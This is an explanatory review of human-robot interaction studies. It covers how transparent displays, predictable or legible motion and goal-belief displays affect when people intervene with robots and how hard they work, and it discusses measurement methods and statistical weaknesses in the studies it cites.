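# How robot transparency and predictability affect human intervention and workload in shared tasks

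## What do transparency, predictability, intervention and workload mean here?

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people direct, supervise and work alongside robots. A growing part of the field concerns tasks that people and robots share, such as when a driver monitors a car that steers itself or an assembly worker fits parts next to a robot arm. Besides doing the task, the person must decide when to watch the robot, when to correct it and when to leave it alone. Engineers and psychologists have long suspected that these decisions would take less effort if people could tell what the robot was doing and what it was about to do.

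Testing that idea requires distinguishing how often people intervene, whether they intervene at the right moments, and how hard they work. People may rarely interrupt a robot because they have stopped checking it, and someone who never touches the controls may still be worn out from watching. Researchers use most of the central terms in more than one sense, so the definitions have to come first.

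### Sharing a task with a robot

In shared control, human commands and robot assistance jointly steer one machine. A car with lane-keeping assistance is an everyday case: driver and car both apply force to the same steering wheel. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, make this simultaneity part of their definition. Many systems mix the two inputs numerically. A blending coefficient α, which *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines on a scale from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control), sets the weight of each party. In the simplest case

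executed command = (1 − α) × human command + α × robot command.

Many papers use "shared autonomy" to mean shared control. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, treats the two terms as interchangeable.

In supervisory control, the robot does the task while the person watches and steps in when necessary. If the same driver uses a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on the motorway, control changes from shared to supervisory. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for remote robots that could reach intermediate goals unaided once a human had set them. For vehicles, *Toward AI standardization* (2025) classes control as supervisory when the human no longer acts continuously, so that only one party is active at a time.

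A person and a robot can also work side by side, each doing part of one job. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses clearing a table as its running example. Nobody steers the robot, but the person has to work out which plate the robot is reaching for in order to pick up a different one.

An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, overrides, stops or takes over from a robot. Under supervisory control, it is usually a distinct event, such as the driver grabbing the wheel. At the dinner table, it might mean telling the robot to put a glass down or pushing its arm aside. Interventions are harder to identify under shared control because the person is always operating the controls. An intervention is then a command that opposes or corrects the robot's assistance, and researchers must decide which commands count as corrections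 rather than ordinary steering. Many report the total amount of input instead.

### Seeing through a machine and seeing into it

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. An exoskeleton is transparent in the mechanical sense if it follows its wearer's movements without noticeable resistance, and a remote-controlled arm is transparent if the operator seems to handle distant objects directly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this "seeing-through" transparency, where the user should notice the technology as little as possible. "Seeing-into" transparency makes the machine more noticeable, so that the user can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review by Alonso and de la Puente, lists both senses and several more, and calls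 transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many meanings packed into it. From here on, this report uses "transparency" only in the seeing-into sense.

Even that sense covers two things that an experimenter can vary separately. Transparency, more narrowly, means showing what a robot is doing, what its software has registered about the scene or what it will do next, through display, speech or motion. An explanation states why the robot does it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy with the help of a software agent. In one condition the agent's message read "Change to convoy path recommended"; in another the message also gave the reason, dense fog in the area. Only the second message contains an explanation, yet the researchers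 treated the two as lower and higher levels of transparency. Kim and Hinds (2006) went further and defined transparency as the robot offering explanations of its actions. A result labelled "transparency" may therefore come from a status display, stated reasons or both.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

A robot can also inform people through its movement, without a display. Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

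Suppose two objects stand close together and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, because anyone who knew the target would expect it, but it isn't legible, because at first the hand could be heading for either object. If the hand instead swings out to the right, away from the other object, the motion is legible because an observer can identify the target early, but it isn't predictable because nobody would have expected the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, which people make an effort to keep neat for other readers, although their friends would expect a diary to be in the usual scrawl. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found experimentally that the two properties can contradict each other, as their mathematical model implied.

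The property that helps depends on what the person already knows. A teammate who has to choose a different object needs early clues about the robot's goal, but someone who has just told the robot which object to fetch already knows the goal and may find the robot's swing alarming.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, keep the same distinction and note that a robot with a clear goal can still move unpredictably, since jitter or sudden replanning can surprise people. They also propose estimating what people expect partly from their interventions, so that motions people tend to let continue count as more predictable. This is sensible for training a robot, but it would be circular as a test of whether predictability reduces interventions, because interventions would already be part of the measure of predictability. They call their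 estimates proxies and want them checked against other measures, including people's own reports of surprise.

A robot's plan is explicable if it matches what the observer expects, given the observer's own understanding of the task. For example, a delivery robot might take the long corridor because its map marks the short one as blocked. The plan is good, but it is inexplicable to a person who does not know about the blockage.

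### What a transparent robot should show

The most widely used answer starts from situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means (comprehension), and anticipating what comes next (projection). For example, a pilot might see three enemy aircraft, work out what their formation indicates about their purpose, and judge how likely they are to attack.

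In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues turned these levels into the SAT model, a list of what a machine should disclose. A later paper from Chen's group, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), illustrates the model with the display of a simulated "robotic mule", a ground robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers.

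| SAT level | What the robot discloses | Example from the mule's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Its location, goal and remaining resources |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | The main factor behind its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success, and uncertainty | Expected arrival time and resource use |

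Level 2 is explanation in the narrower vocabulary above, while Levels 1 and 3 are transparency proper.

Chen and colleagues did not intend their transparency levels to build on one another as Endsley's do. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, which are Levels 1 and 3, without Level 2. Most experiments have nevertheless added the levels cumulatively, comparing Level 1 with Levels 1+2 and then with Levels 1+2+3. The top condition therefore differs from the bottom one in both the kind and amount of information, so either could cause a benefit or a drawback.

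The labels also mean different things in different studies. Mercado and colleagues (2016) included uncertainty in their highest level, while Stowers and colleagues (2016) made it a separate condition. In the convoy experiment, "high transparency" added only the age of the fog report, which gives no information about the future and which participants could find ambiguous. These differences matter because the model is widely used. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used it to design their displays. The 2018 paper extends the model so that information also flows from the human to the machine, with each disclosing goals, reasoning and projections.

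Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already argued for two directions of transparency, though in a different sense. Robot-to-human transparency covers what people should know about the robot: the purpose it was designed for, its current task and progress, its method of analysis, and its information about its surroundings. Robot-of-human transparency covers the information about people that the robot should show it has: who is responsible for which task, and whether someone is tired or overloaded.

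Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. A status line showing that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life would keep the operator from intervening unnecessarily, but if it showed that the robot was supposed to be flying back to base, the hovering would suggest a fault and prompt the operator to step in.

### Counting interventions, and judging them

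That example also shows why the number of interventions alone is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues sort people's decisions by whether the machine was right, and their scheme also applies to robots that act by themselves.

| | Robot would have succeeded | Robot would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person leaves it alone | Proper use | Overreliance |
| Person intervenes | Unneeded intervention | Needed intervention |

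They add the case in which the person rightly overrides the machine but then makes the wrong correction, so even a needed intervention can fail. A transparent interface is meant to promote two of the cases in this scheme, proper use and needed intervention. That requires trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the robot can do. Chen and colleagues stress that transparency should not be expected to raise trust in every case, since a person who understands an unreliable machine ought to trust it less. A good display could therefore increase the number of interventions.

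To fill in the table, an experimenter has to know what the robot would have done without intervention. This is easy with scripted failures in a simulator but much harder with a real robot, because intervening prevents the experimenter from seeing what would have happened. Perhaps for that reason, many studies record simpler measures.

The simplest measure of intervention is the number of interventions, which treats a brief tap and a ten-second struggle alike. Time spent commanding the robot captures duration but leaves out the monitoring between commands, which may take close attention. In shared control, researchers often add up the size of the commands. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), by Javdani and colleagues, used total user input to measure effort when ten participants picked up objects with a robot arm. Participants separately reported which system they preferred.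 Measuring preference separately was wise, because users in the group's follow-up, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), which also measured idle time and collisions, differed widely in what they wanted from the assistance.

However, joystick input measures hand movement, and physical effort can change without a change in mental load. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) compared four ways of dividing a physical task between a person and a robot. Ratings of physical demand differed significantly between the four (F = 63.35, p < 0.0001), but ratings of mental demand did not (F = 1.19, p = 0.32). A system that halves joystick movement may leave its user thinking just as hard, or harder if the user now has to work out what the assistance is doing.

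Studies of automated cars tend to record when the driver takes over, usually as the delay after a warning or the first sign of trouble. A short delay is good only if the takeover was necessary and the driver then did the right thing. Low values on other measures can also be misleading. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that less time or fewer actions per trial may mean that the attempt failed before the person could do much.

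### Measuring what goes on in the person's head

Researchers commonly measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation, ask participants what the robot is doing, why, and what will happen next, and then score the answers against the facts. The robotic mule experiments used queries of this type. SAGAT tests what people know instead of asking how aware they feel, but the pauses interrupt the task and may teach participants what to look out for. A person can also answer every question correctly and still intervene too late.

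Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task demands. It can only be measured indirectly. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Hagenow and colleagues found it to be the most common evaluation tool in their 195 papers. Participants fill it in after the task, so it depends on memory and misses short peaks in workload. Its effort scale also combines physical and mental energy, according to *The interplay of user preference and precision in different gaze-based interaction methods* (2025).

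A summed score can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to thinking. *GEAR* (2025) compared eye gaze with a touchscreen for working with a robot on assembly tasks. In the harder of its two tasks, the overall scores differed significantly (p = 0.035), but mental demand alone did not. Mental demand is the scale to read first when a study reports the scales separately.

A secondary task gets at workload from outside. Participants do something else at the same time, such as watching for signals, and the experimenter measures how much one task suffers from the other. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) did this with 16 participants, who operated a robot arm either by joystick or by supervisory control with eye gaze. Its measure of interference was the percentage change in completion time:

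cost = 100 × (time with monitoring − time without) / time without.

Supervisory control produced less slowing on average and a lower mean NASA-TLX score (18.26 against 32.54). Agreement between two such different measures is more convincing than either alone. The method's weakness is that people choose how to divide their attention. Someone who neglects the signals to protect the main task will show little slowing, so a study has to report performance on both tasks. The extra task also adds to the workload.

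Eye tracking could measure workload continuously without questions or extra tasks. Pupils tend to widen under mental effort, but they also react to light, and the signal can be inconsistent. *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025) compared a pupil-size index with NASA-TLX answers in people wearing a powered leg suit and found a stronger correlation for the right eye than for the left. A stress index based on heartbeat showed no significant effect. A shortage of varied data is part of the problem. *GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) provides recordings of people working beside industrial robots, but only from one laboratory and from healthy adults in a narrow age range.

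Some workload measures record signals from the brain itself. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and near-infrared spectroscopy tracks blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain. Both follow changes from moment to moment, but head and muscle movements interfere with the signal, which is a serious drawback when the participant is handing parts to a robot. Neither measures workload directly, so researchers have to calibrate the signal against tasks of known difficulty, often with NASA-TLX as the reference.

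Small samples limit all of these measures. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants among the shared-control papers that tested more than two people. Even with 16 participants, the lunar-arm experiment's NASA-TLX difference of 14 points had an uncertainty range of about 4 to 24. With the same spread of answers, a five-point difference would have been indistinguishable from zero, so a small study that reports "no effect on workload" may have missed a modest effect.

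## Why might an understandable robot be interrupted less and need less attention?

Most explanations start from a person's uncertainty about what the robot will do next. Someone who is unsure has to allow for everything it might do, and stopping it early is one way to stay safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot swings a box towards a shelf. A supervisor who doesn't know where the arm will stop may halt it for fear of a collision. If the robot projects a light onto the spot where it will put the box, the supervisor can see that there is enough room and let it carry on. If this explanation is right, anything that helps people predict the robot's next move should reduce unnecessary interventions. The explanation would be wrong if people predicted better but still interrupted just as many good actions.

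In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) tested whether cues on a robot's screen help people predict its movements. They ran two laboratory experiments with 42 participants each. An industrial robot arm faced the participant across a table and reached for one of six coloured squares, and the participant had to tap the matching square on a tablet as quickly as possible. For one group, the screen showed a pair of eyes that turned to the target a second before the arm moved. Another group saw arrows, and a third saw a blank screen. In the first experiment, participants took 3.7 seconds on average with the eyes and 4.4 seconds with the blank screen; in the second, the averages were 3.6 and 4.1. Arrows helped less than eyes. Participants could not stop the arm, so the experiments could not show whether faster prediction reduces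 interruptions.

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) found that people made fewer unneeded interventions when robots followed a safety rule learned from supervisors' interventions than when they followed the standard rule (p = 0.033). Participants supervised a team of robots that had to avoid obstacles, and could intervene by removing an obstacle. An intervention was unneeded if all the nearby robots had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it. However, a rule that was simply more cautious also reduced unneeded interventions, and the two rules did not differ significantly. People may therefore have been responding to the extra caution rather than to the match with their own expectations.

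### Monitoring as sampling

Supervisors rarely watch a robot continuously. They look, turn to something else, and have to decide when to look back. Since the 1960s, human-factors researchers have treated this as sampling, in which each look provides information that becomes less reliable as time passes.

John Senders calculated how often someone would need to look at a dial to keep track of its pointer. The rate depends on the pointer's bandwidth W, the highest frequency in its movement, in cycles per second. Reconstructing the movement takes at least 2W samples per second, according to a theorem from signal theory. Someone would therefore need to look at a dial with a bandwidth of 0.5 at least every second, and at one with a bandwidth of 0.05 at least every ten seconds.

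Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated his dial-watching experiment with 86 participants, where Senders had used five. They watched six dials on a screen and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. Faster dials again drew more glances, but the relationship was flatter than the theorem implies. Senders' own results fit the line

glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61 × W,

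and the new results came close to it. On that line, people look at the slowest dial (W = 0.03) more than three times as often as they need to, and at the fastest (W = 0.48) only about half as often. Senders suspected that people forgot what the slow dials had shown.

What participants could see on the dials also mattered. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. An older model by Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues describe, explains such behaviour through risk:

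risk of not looking = chance that a limit has been crossed since the last look × cost of missing it.

The person looks wherever the risk is highest. Looking resets the risk there to zero, while the risks elsewhere keep growing. People should therefore look at a robot more often when their uncertainty about it grows faster or when a missed error would have worse consequences. For example, they should look often at an arm that carries a knife, even if its movements are predictable.

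Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, set out a procedure for choosing the wait between looks that gives the best overall payoff. A much simpler calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each look costs c, the robot makes r errors per minute on average, and an unnoticed error costs k for every minute it lasts. Someone who looks every T minutes will notice an error, on average, T/2 minutes after it began. The total cost per minute is then

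c/T + r × k × T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c / (r × k)). If errors become four times rarer, the best interval doubles. If they become four times as costly, it halves. When a robot shows its plan, r includes only the errors that the person could not have foreseen at the last look, so the interval can grow even if the robot errs as often as before.

According to the theory of dial-watching, people need to look only half as often if each glance shows them the pointer's speed as well as its position. Showing the robot's next move should likewise make each glance useful for longer.

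People should check a predictable robot less often as they learn its routine, and mostly when an error is likely or would be serious. If they kept checking it as often as they check an erratic one, its predictability would not have reduced the attention they give it. If they checked it less and also missed more errors, the more likely explanation would be that their vigilance had lapsed.

The saving may be smaller than the theory suggests. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's sampling with the optimum in a task that penalized both samples and inaccurate predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were best. People might therefore check a predictable robot more often than necessary. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of a flight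 simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best pattern of looks was the same however reliable the automation was, so looking less at a reliable machine isn't always efficient.

The robot-eyes experiments also show that a study can easily overstate the saving in attention if it counts only looks at the arm. In the middle block of the first experiment, participants looked at the arm about 20 times per six trials when the screen showed eyes and 31 times when it was blank. But they looked at the screen 16 times with the eyes and 3 times without, so the total was 36 looks with the eyes and 34 without. In the second experiment, the totals were 33 and 29. The eyes shifted people's attention from the arm to the screen without reducing the total number of looks.

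The middle block included two trials in which the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square. Afterwards the eyes group lost its speed advantage, and in the second experiment it also looked at the arm more. Sampling theory would predict this increase, since the cue had become less reliable.

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, found results that fit the theory less well. Twelve people watched recordings of two robots for eight minutes and then explained why their gaze had shifted. Some realised that they had disengaged when a scene became predictable, as the theory implies. But participants gave sustained attention to robots whose intentions they could read, and watched passively when the intentions were unclear. One was bored while a robot was stuck and re-engaged when it seemed to discover a new object. Uncertainty probably gave these viewers little reason to look, because missing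 an error had no consequences for them. They also explained their gaze shifts from memory, and being told to talk aloud to the robots may have affected where they looked.

### Trust, memory and earlier detection

Transparency may also improve trust calibration by helping people judge when to leave a robot alone. Well-calibrated trust should lead people to correct a larger share of the robot's errors and interrupt a smaller share of its correct actions.

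An experiment has to measure both, since trust can change behaviour whether or not it is justified. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reports that people monitor automation less as they trust it more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can do well with a very accurate system by accepting all its suggestions, even if they cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

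Signal detection theory separates better judgement from a mere change in willingness to intervene. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) applied it to people who judged whether a robot arm's planned motion would end in a collision. The measure of judgement is

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who merely becomes more suspicious will stop more bad actions and more good ones, and d′ can stay the same. If transparency improves calibration, d′ should rise. If h and f move up or down together while d′ stays put, people have only become more or less willing to step in.

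When everything worked, trust in the robot-eyes experiments grew no more with the cues than without them. After the misleading trials in the first experiment, average trust in the eyes group fell from 3.75 to 2.36 on a five-point scale, then recovered to 3.39 in the next, error-free block. People evidently responded to the cue's reliability, but trust ratings alone don't show whether they would have stopped the arm at the right moments.

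An understandable robot may also place less demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A supervisor who returns to a robot after answering the phone has to remember what it was doing or work it out again. With a display of the robot's goal and progress, the supervisor needs to do neither. If this effect matters, people with such a display should resume supervision faster after an interruption and do better on a memory task while supervising.

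Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch included a memory task, in which participants had to remember numbers of shapes after choosing a square. Participants who chose faster scored better, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.47 between choice time and memory score in the two experiments, but the three groups did not differ significantly. A faster choice also left more time for the memory task, so the correlations don't show that the eyes freed working memory. A fair test would give everyone the same time for the memory task.

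Transparency could also expose errors sooner. If a robot picks up a blue part and its display marks the red bin as the destination, the person can correct it before the arm gets there. Christoffersen and Woods, cited by Van de Merwe and colleagues, argue that feedback about changes in a machine's state helps people anticipate what comes next and recognise abnormal patterns. Predictable behaviour should help too, because departures from routine stand out. If errors are exposed sooner, corrections should come earlier and h should rise.

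Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect with legible motion in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 shapes in holes of matching colours, and they could correct it by pushing it towards the right hole. They did not correct the arm earlier when its motion was legible than when it was ordinary, predictable motion. Legible motion also did not significantly change h or f, though each condition had only ten people.

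### The cost of reading the information

People get these benefits only if they take in what the robot shows them, which itself takes attention. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that a display can save effort by showing something the operator would otherwise have to infer, or add effort by giving the operator more to process. Which effect is larger may depend as much on the display's design as on how much information it shows.

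In Eisma and colleagues' dial experiment, layout affected how much more often people looked at faster dials. Glances per second rose by 1.00 for each unit of bandwidth when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but by 0.44 when they were towards the edges, in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. If operators have to turn away from the work to read a robot's status panel, their glances at it could likewise increase less as the panel changes faster.

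If the effort of reading a robot's display outweighs the benefits, mental workload should rise as the display becomes fuller, or performance on other tasks should fall, even though people understand the robot better. If the benefits are greater, workload should fall or performance on other tasks should improve. In the first robot-eyes experiment, the average NASA-TLX workload score was 62.8 with the eyes and 55.5 with the blank screen, and the statistical evidence weakly favoured no difference. In the second, the averages were 56.5 and 66.5, and the evidence moderately favoured a difference. Both experiments used the same task and cues, but each group had only 14 people.

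### Why interventions can rise or fall

Less uncertainty should reduce unneeded interventions, while earlier detection should increase needed ones. The effect on the total therefore depends on how often the robot goes wrong. If e is the robot's error rate, and a person intervenes at most once per action, then

intervention rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f.

The first term counts needed interventions and the second counts unneeded ones. When transparency raises h and lowers f, the total falls only if

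e < (drop in f) / (drop in f + rise in h).

In an invented example, transparency raises h from 60% to 90% and lowers f from 37.5% to 12.5%. The table shows the results over 100 actions.

| Robot errors | Robot | Needed interventions | Unneeded interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Opaque | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | Transparent | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 60 | Opaque | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| 60 | Transparent | 54 | 5 | 59 |

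The break-even error rate is 25 / (25 + 30), or about 45%. The person's judgement improves by the same amount in both cases, with d′ rising from about 0.6 to 2.4, but interventions fall with the better robot and rise with the worse one. A person who reached h = 90% just by becoming more suspicious, with no improvement in d′, would also interrupt about 76% of the robot's correct actions.

In practice, h and f need not change in such a balanced way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that was wrong a quarter of the time. Explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input led them to accept correct advice more often (a lower f) but did not detectably change how often they overrode wrong advice (h). Because there was less wrong advice than correct advice, a change in h would have been harder to detect. If only f falls, people intervene less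 at any error rate below 100%.

The formula also treats h and f as independent of e, but people adjust to the robot in front of them. Wang and colleagues programmed their robot arm to fail in either 25% or 75% of trials. People missed 2.8% of the better robot's errors and 11.3% of the worse robot's, and they interrupted 9.8% of the better robot's correct actions and 2.0% of the worse robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and so overlook more of its errors. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

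With these figures, the formula gives about 32 interventions per 100 actions for the better robot and 67 for the worse one. A person with perfect judgement would correct every error and interrupt nothing else, intervening 25 times with the better robot and 75 times with the worse one. An ideal display would therefore lead people to interrupt the worse robot more often than they did.

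## Do people give fewer commands when a robot shows what it thinks they want?

People who cannot use their own arms can feed themselves or pick up a cup by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Steering every movement is slow, so many systems infer from the joystick commands which object the person wants and move the arm part of the way there. The person usually cannot see what the system has inferred.

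*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a tissue that lies near a cup. At first, the arm could be heading for either object. If the software has inferred that the person wants the tissue, the person could let go of the joystick, but has no way of knowing this and keeps steering. If it has inferred the cup instead, the person finds out only when the arm veers off course. Displaying the inferred goal might prevent both the unnecessary steering and the late correction.

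### How the software infers a goal

The software starts with a list of possible goals and gives each one a probability. Together, these probabilities are called the robot's belief. After each command, the software updates the belief using Bayes' rule:

new belief in a goal ∝ probability of the command if the person wants that goal × old belief in the goal.

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. To estimate how probable a command is, most such systems assume that people prefer commands that bring the arm closer to their goal with little effort. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, define the cost of a command a, for a person who wants goal θ, as

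Q = change in distance to θ + size of a.

The probability of the command is proportional to exp(−β × Q), so commands with a higher Q are less likely. A larger β means the software models people as choosing more carefully.

Suppose the robot's belief starts at 50% for a fork and 50% for a cup, and the person pushes the joystick to the left. If someone who wants the fork is three times as likely to push left as someone who wants the cup, the belief becomes 75% fork and 25% cup. A second left push makes it 90% and 10%. But if both objects are to the left, the push is equally likely either way, and the belief stays at 50% for each no matter how many times the person pushes left.

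The robot uses only the person's commands to update its guess about what they want. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the robot also used the arm's assisted movement, it would treat its own help as evidence that its guess was right.

Some systems wait to assist until one goal is probable enough. In a feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, one such system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold and assisted only 31% of the time. The paper's own method starts assisting earlier by moving in a direction that suits several likely goals. It assumes that people do not change their commands in response to the assistance. That assumption may no longer hold once people can see what the robot thinks they want.

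### What people do when they can see the belief

Hoegerman and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the online study, 25 people watched an animated robot arm begin to move among three coloured objects. They wanted it to reach the green one, and chose whether to steer the arm or let it carry on. Each person saw five arrangements of the objects twice, once with the robot's belief about their goal shown as percentages and once without. They let the robot carry on more often when they could see the percentages (t(24) = 4.271, p < 0.005).

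In the laboratory, ten people used a gamepad to steer a real robot arm to a green cube in three arrangements, again with and without the percentages. The software inferred goals and assisted in the same way in both conditions. Participants gave fewer inputs with the display (t(29) = 2.986, p < 0.005) and said they preferred it.

A paired test has one degree of freedom fewer than it has pairs, so the laboratory test of ten people should have nine, not 29. The researchers seem to have treated ten people's results in three arrangements as 30 independent pairs. Results from the same person are likely to be similar, which would make the laboratory result less certain than its p-value suggests. The t value would have stayed near 3 if each person's three results were unrelated, but would have been only about 1.7 if they were identical, below the 2.26 needed for significance with nine degrees of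 freedom. The online test avoids this problem because it has 24 degrees of freedom for 25 people.

Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people who see the robot's belief intervene more when the robot is wrong and let go more when it is right. In the intervention-rate formula, h would rise and f would fall. But both tests combine all the arrangements, so they show only that people commanded the robot less overall. In the online study, people might simply have become more willing to leave the robot alone. The laboratory result is harder to explain that way. Each attempt there ended only when the arm reached the correct goal, so participants could not save effort by letting the robot finish the wrong task.

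### Treating silence as agreement

If people let go because they can see that the robot is right, their silence is informative. Hoegerman and colleagues built this into the robot's model of the person by changing the cost of a command to

Q = change in distance to θ + b(θ) × size of a,

where b(θ) is the displayed belief in goal θ. Effort now costs a lot if the robot already favours the person's goal, because the person could leave the work to the robot. It costs little if the robot favours something else.

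In an invented example, the robot displays 70% for a fork and 30% for a spoon. Pushing one unit straight towards the wanted object shortens the distance by one. The push has a net penalty of −1 + 0.7 = −0.3 for someone who wants the fork and −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 for someone who wants the spoon. Letting go has a penalty of zero for either person. The person who wants the spoon therefore gains more by pushing, so not pushing suggests that the person wants the fork.

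If people could only push or let go and β were 3, someone who wanted the fork would let go 29% of the time, and someone who wanted the spoon 11%. Letting go for a single moment would raise the estimated probability that the person wants the fork from 70% to about 86%. Under the original cost, a push would have a cost of −1 + 1 = 0 for either object, the same as letting go, so letting go would give no information about which object the person wants.

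The paper's simplified update rule does not compare a command with the alternatives the person did not choose. It assigns letting go of the joystick a cost of zero for every goal, so letting go does not change the percentages. However, while the joystick is still, the robot's share of control, α, rises step by step to a maximum, and it falls again when the person gives a command. In effect, the robot treats the lack of commands as permission to continue towards the goals it rates most likely.

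The new cost also gives corrections more weight. If the fork and spoon lie in opposite directions, the cost of a push towards the spoon is 2.4 units lower for someone who wants the spoon than for someone who wants the fork. Under the original cost, the difference was 2 units.

Hoegerman and colleagues then asked 12 people to do three kitchen tasks with a real robot arm. They had to bring salt or pepper to a plate and put it back, do the same with a can of soda and a mug, and place a spoon or fork beside a plate. Each person did every task with three systems: the original learning rule without a display, the original rule with a display, and the revised rule with a display.

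The software checked every 0.02 seconds whether the person was pressing the joystick, so the number of inputs measures how long people steered. People steered significantly less with the revised rule and display in all three tasks (t(11) = 4.106, 5.806 and 9.636). They also rated that system higher for control, assistance, predicting their goals and adapting to their actions.

The paper compares the combined system with two others but reports only one test of steering time per task, and it doesn't specify which comparison that test refers to. It also doesn't report a separate test of the display against no display in these tasks. The results favour the combination, but they don't show how much of the reduction in steering time came from people seeing the robot's belief and how much from the robot interpreting their commands differently.

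### How much the display should show

A display can show the robot's goal, the path it plans to take, or the probability of every goal it is considering. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, compared showing the goal alone with showing both the goal and the path. Their 27 participants used a robot arm to pick up objects while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. One group saw no information about the assistance, another saw a sphere around the inferred target, and a third saw the sphere and images of the robot's hand along its planned path.

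| Display | Share of movement without user input | Predictability rating (out of 5) | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 2.22 | 63.1 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 | 64.7 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 | 77.0 |

Compared with no display, showing the goal and path together significantly increased the time people left the controls alone (p = 0.010) and their ratings of predictability (p = 0.031). Showing only the goal did not significantly change either measure, and the differences in usability were not significant.

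The path may have mattered because a robot arm sometimes has to move away from its target, for example to get around a joint limit. Someone who sees only the target may take the detour for a mistake. In this experiment, letting go also made the arm move much more slowly when assistance was weakest, because the robot's command then had a weight of only 0.25.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* that showing the goal was enough to improve a different outcome. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling. The assistance stayed the same, but its feedback varied. In some conditions, a tablet showed either a box around the most likely object or boxes with probabilities for all the candidates. In others, a voice through headphones either named the most likely object or read out the probabilities of the leading ones.

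With any of these kinds of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the real one more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. Adding probabilities brought no significant further improvement.

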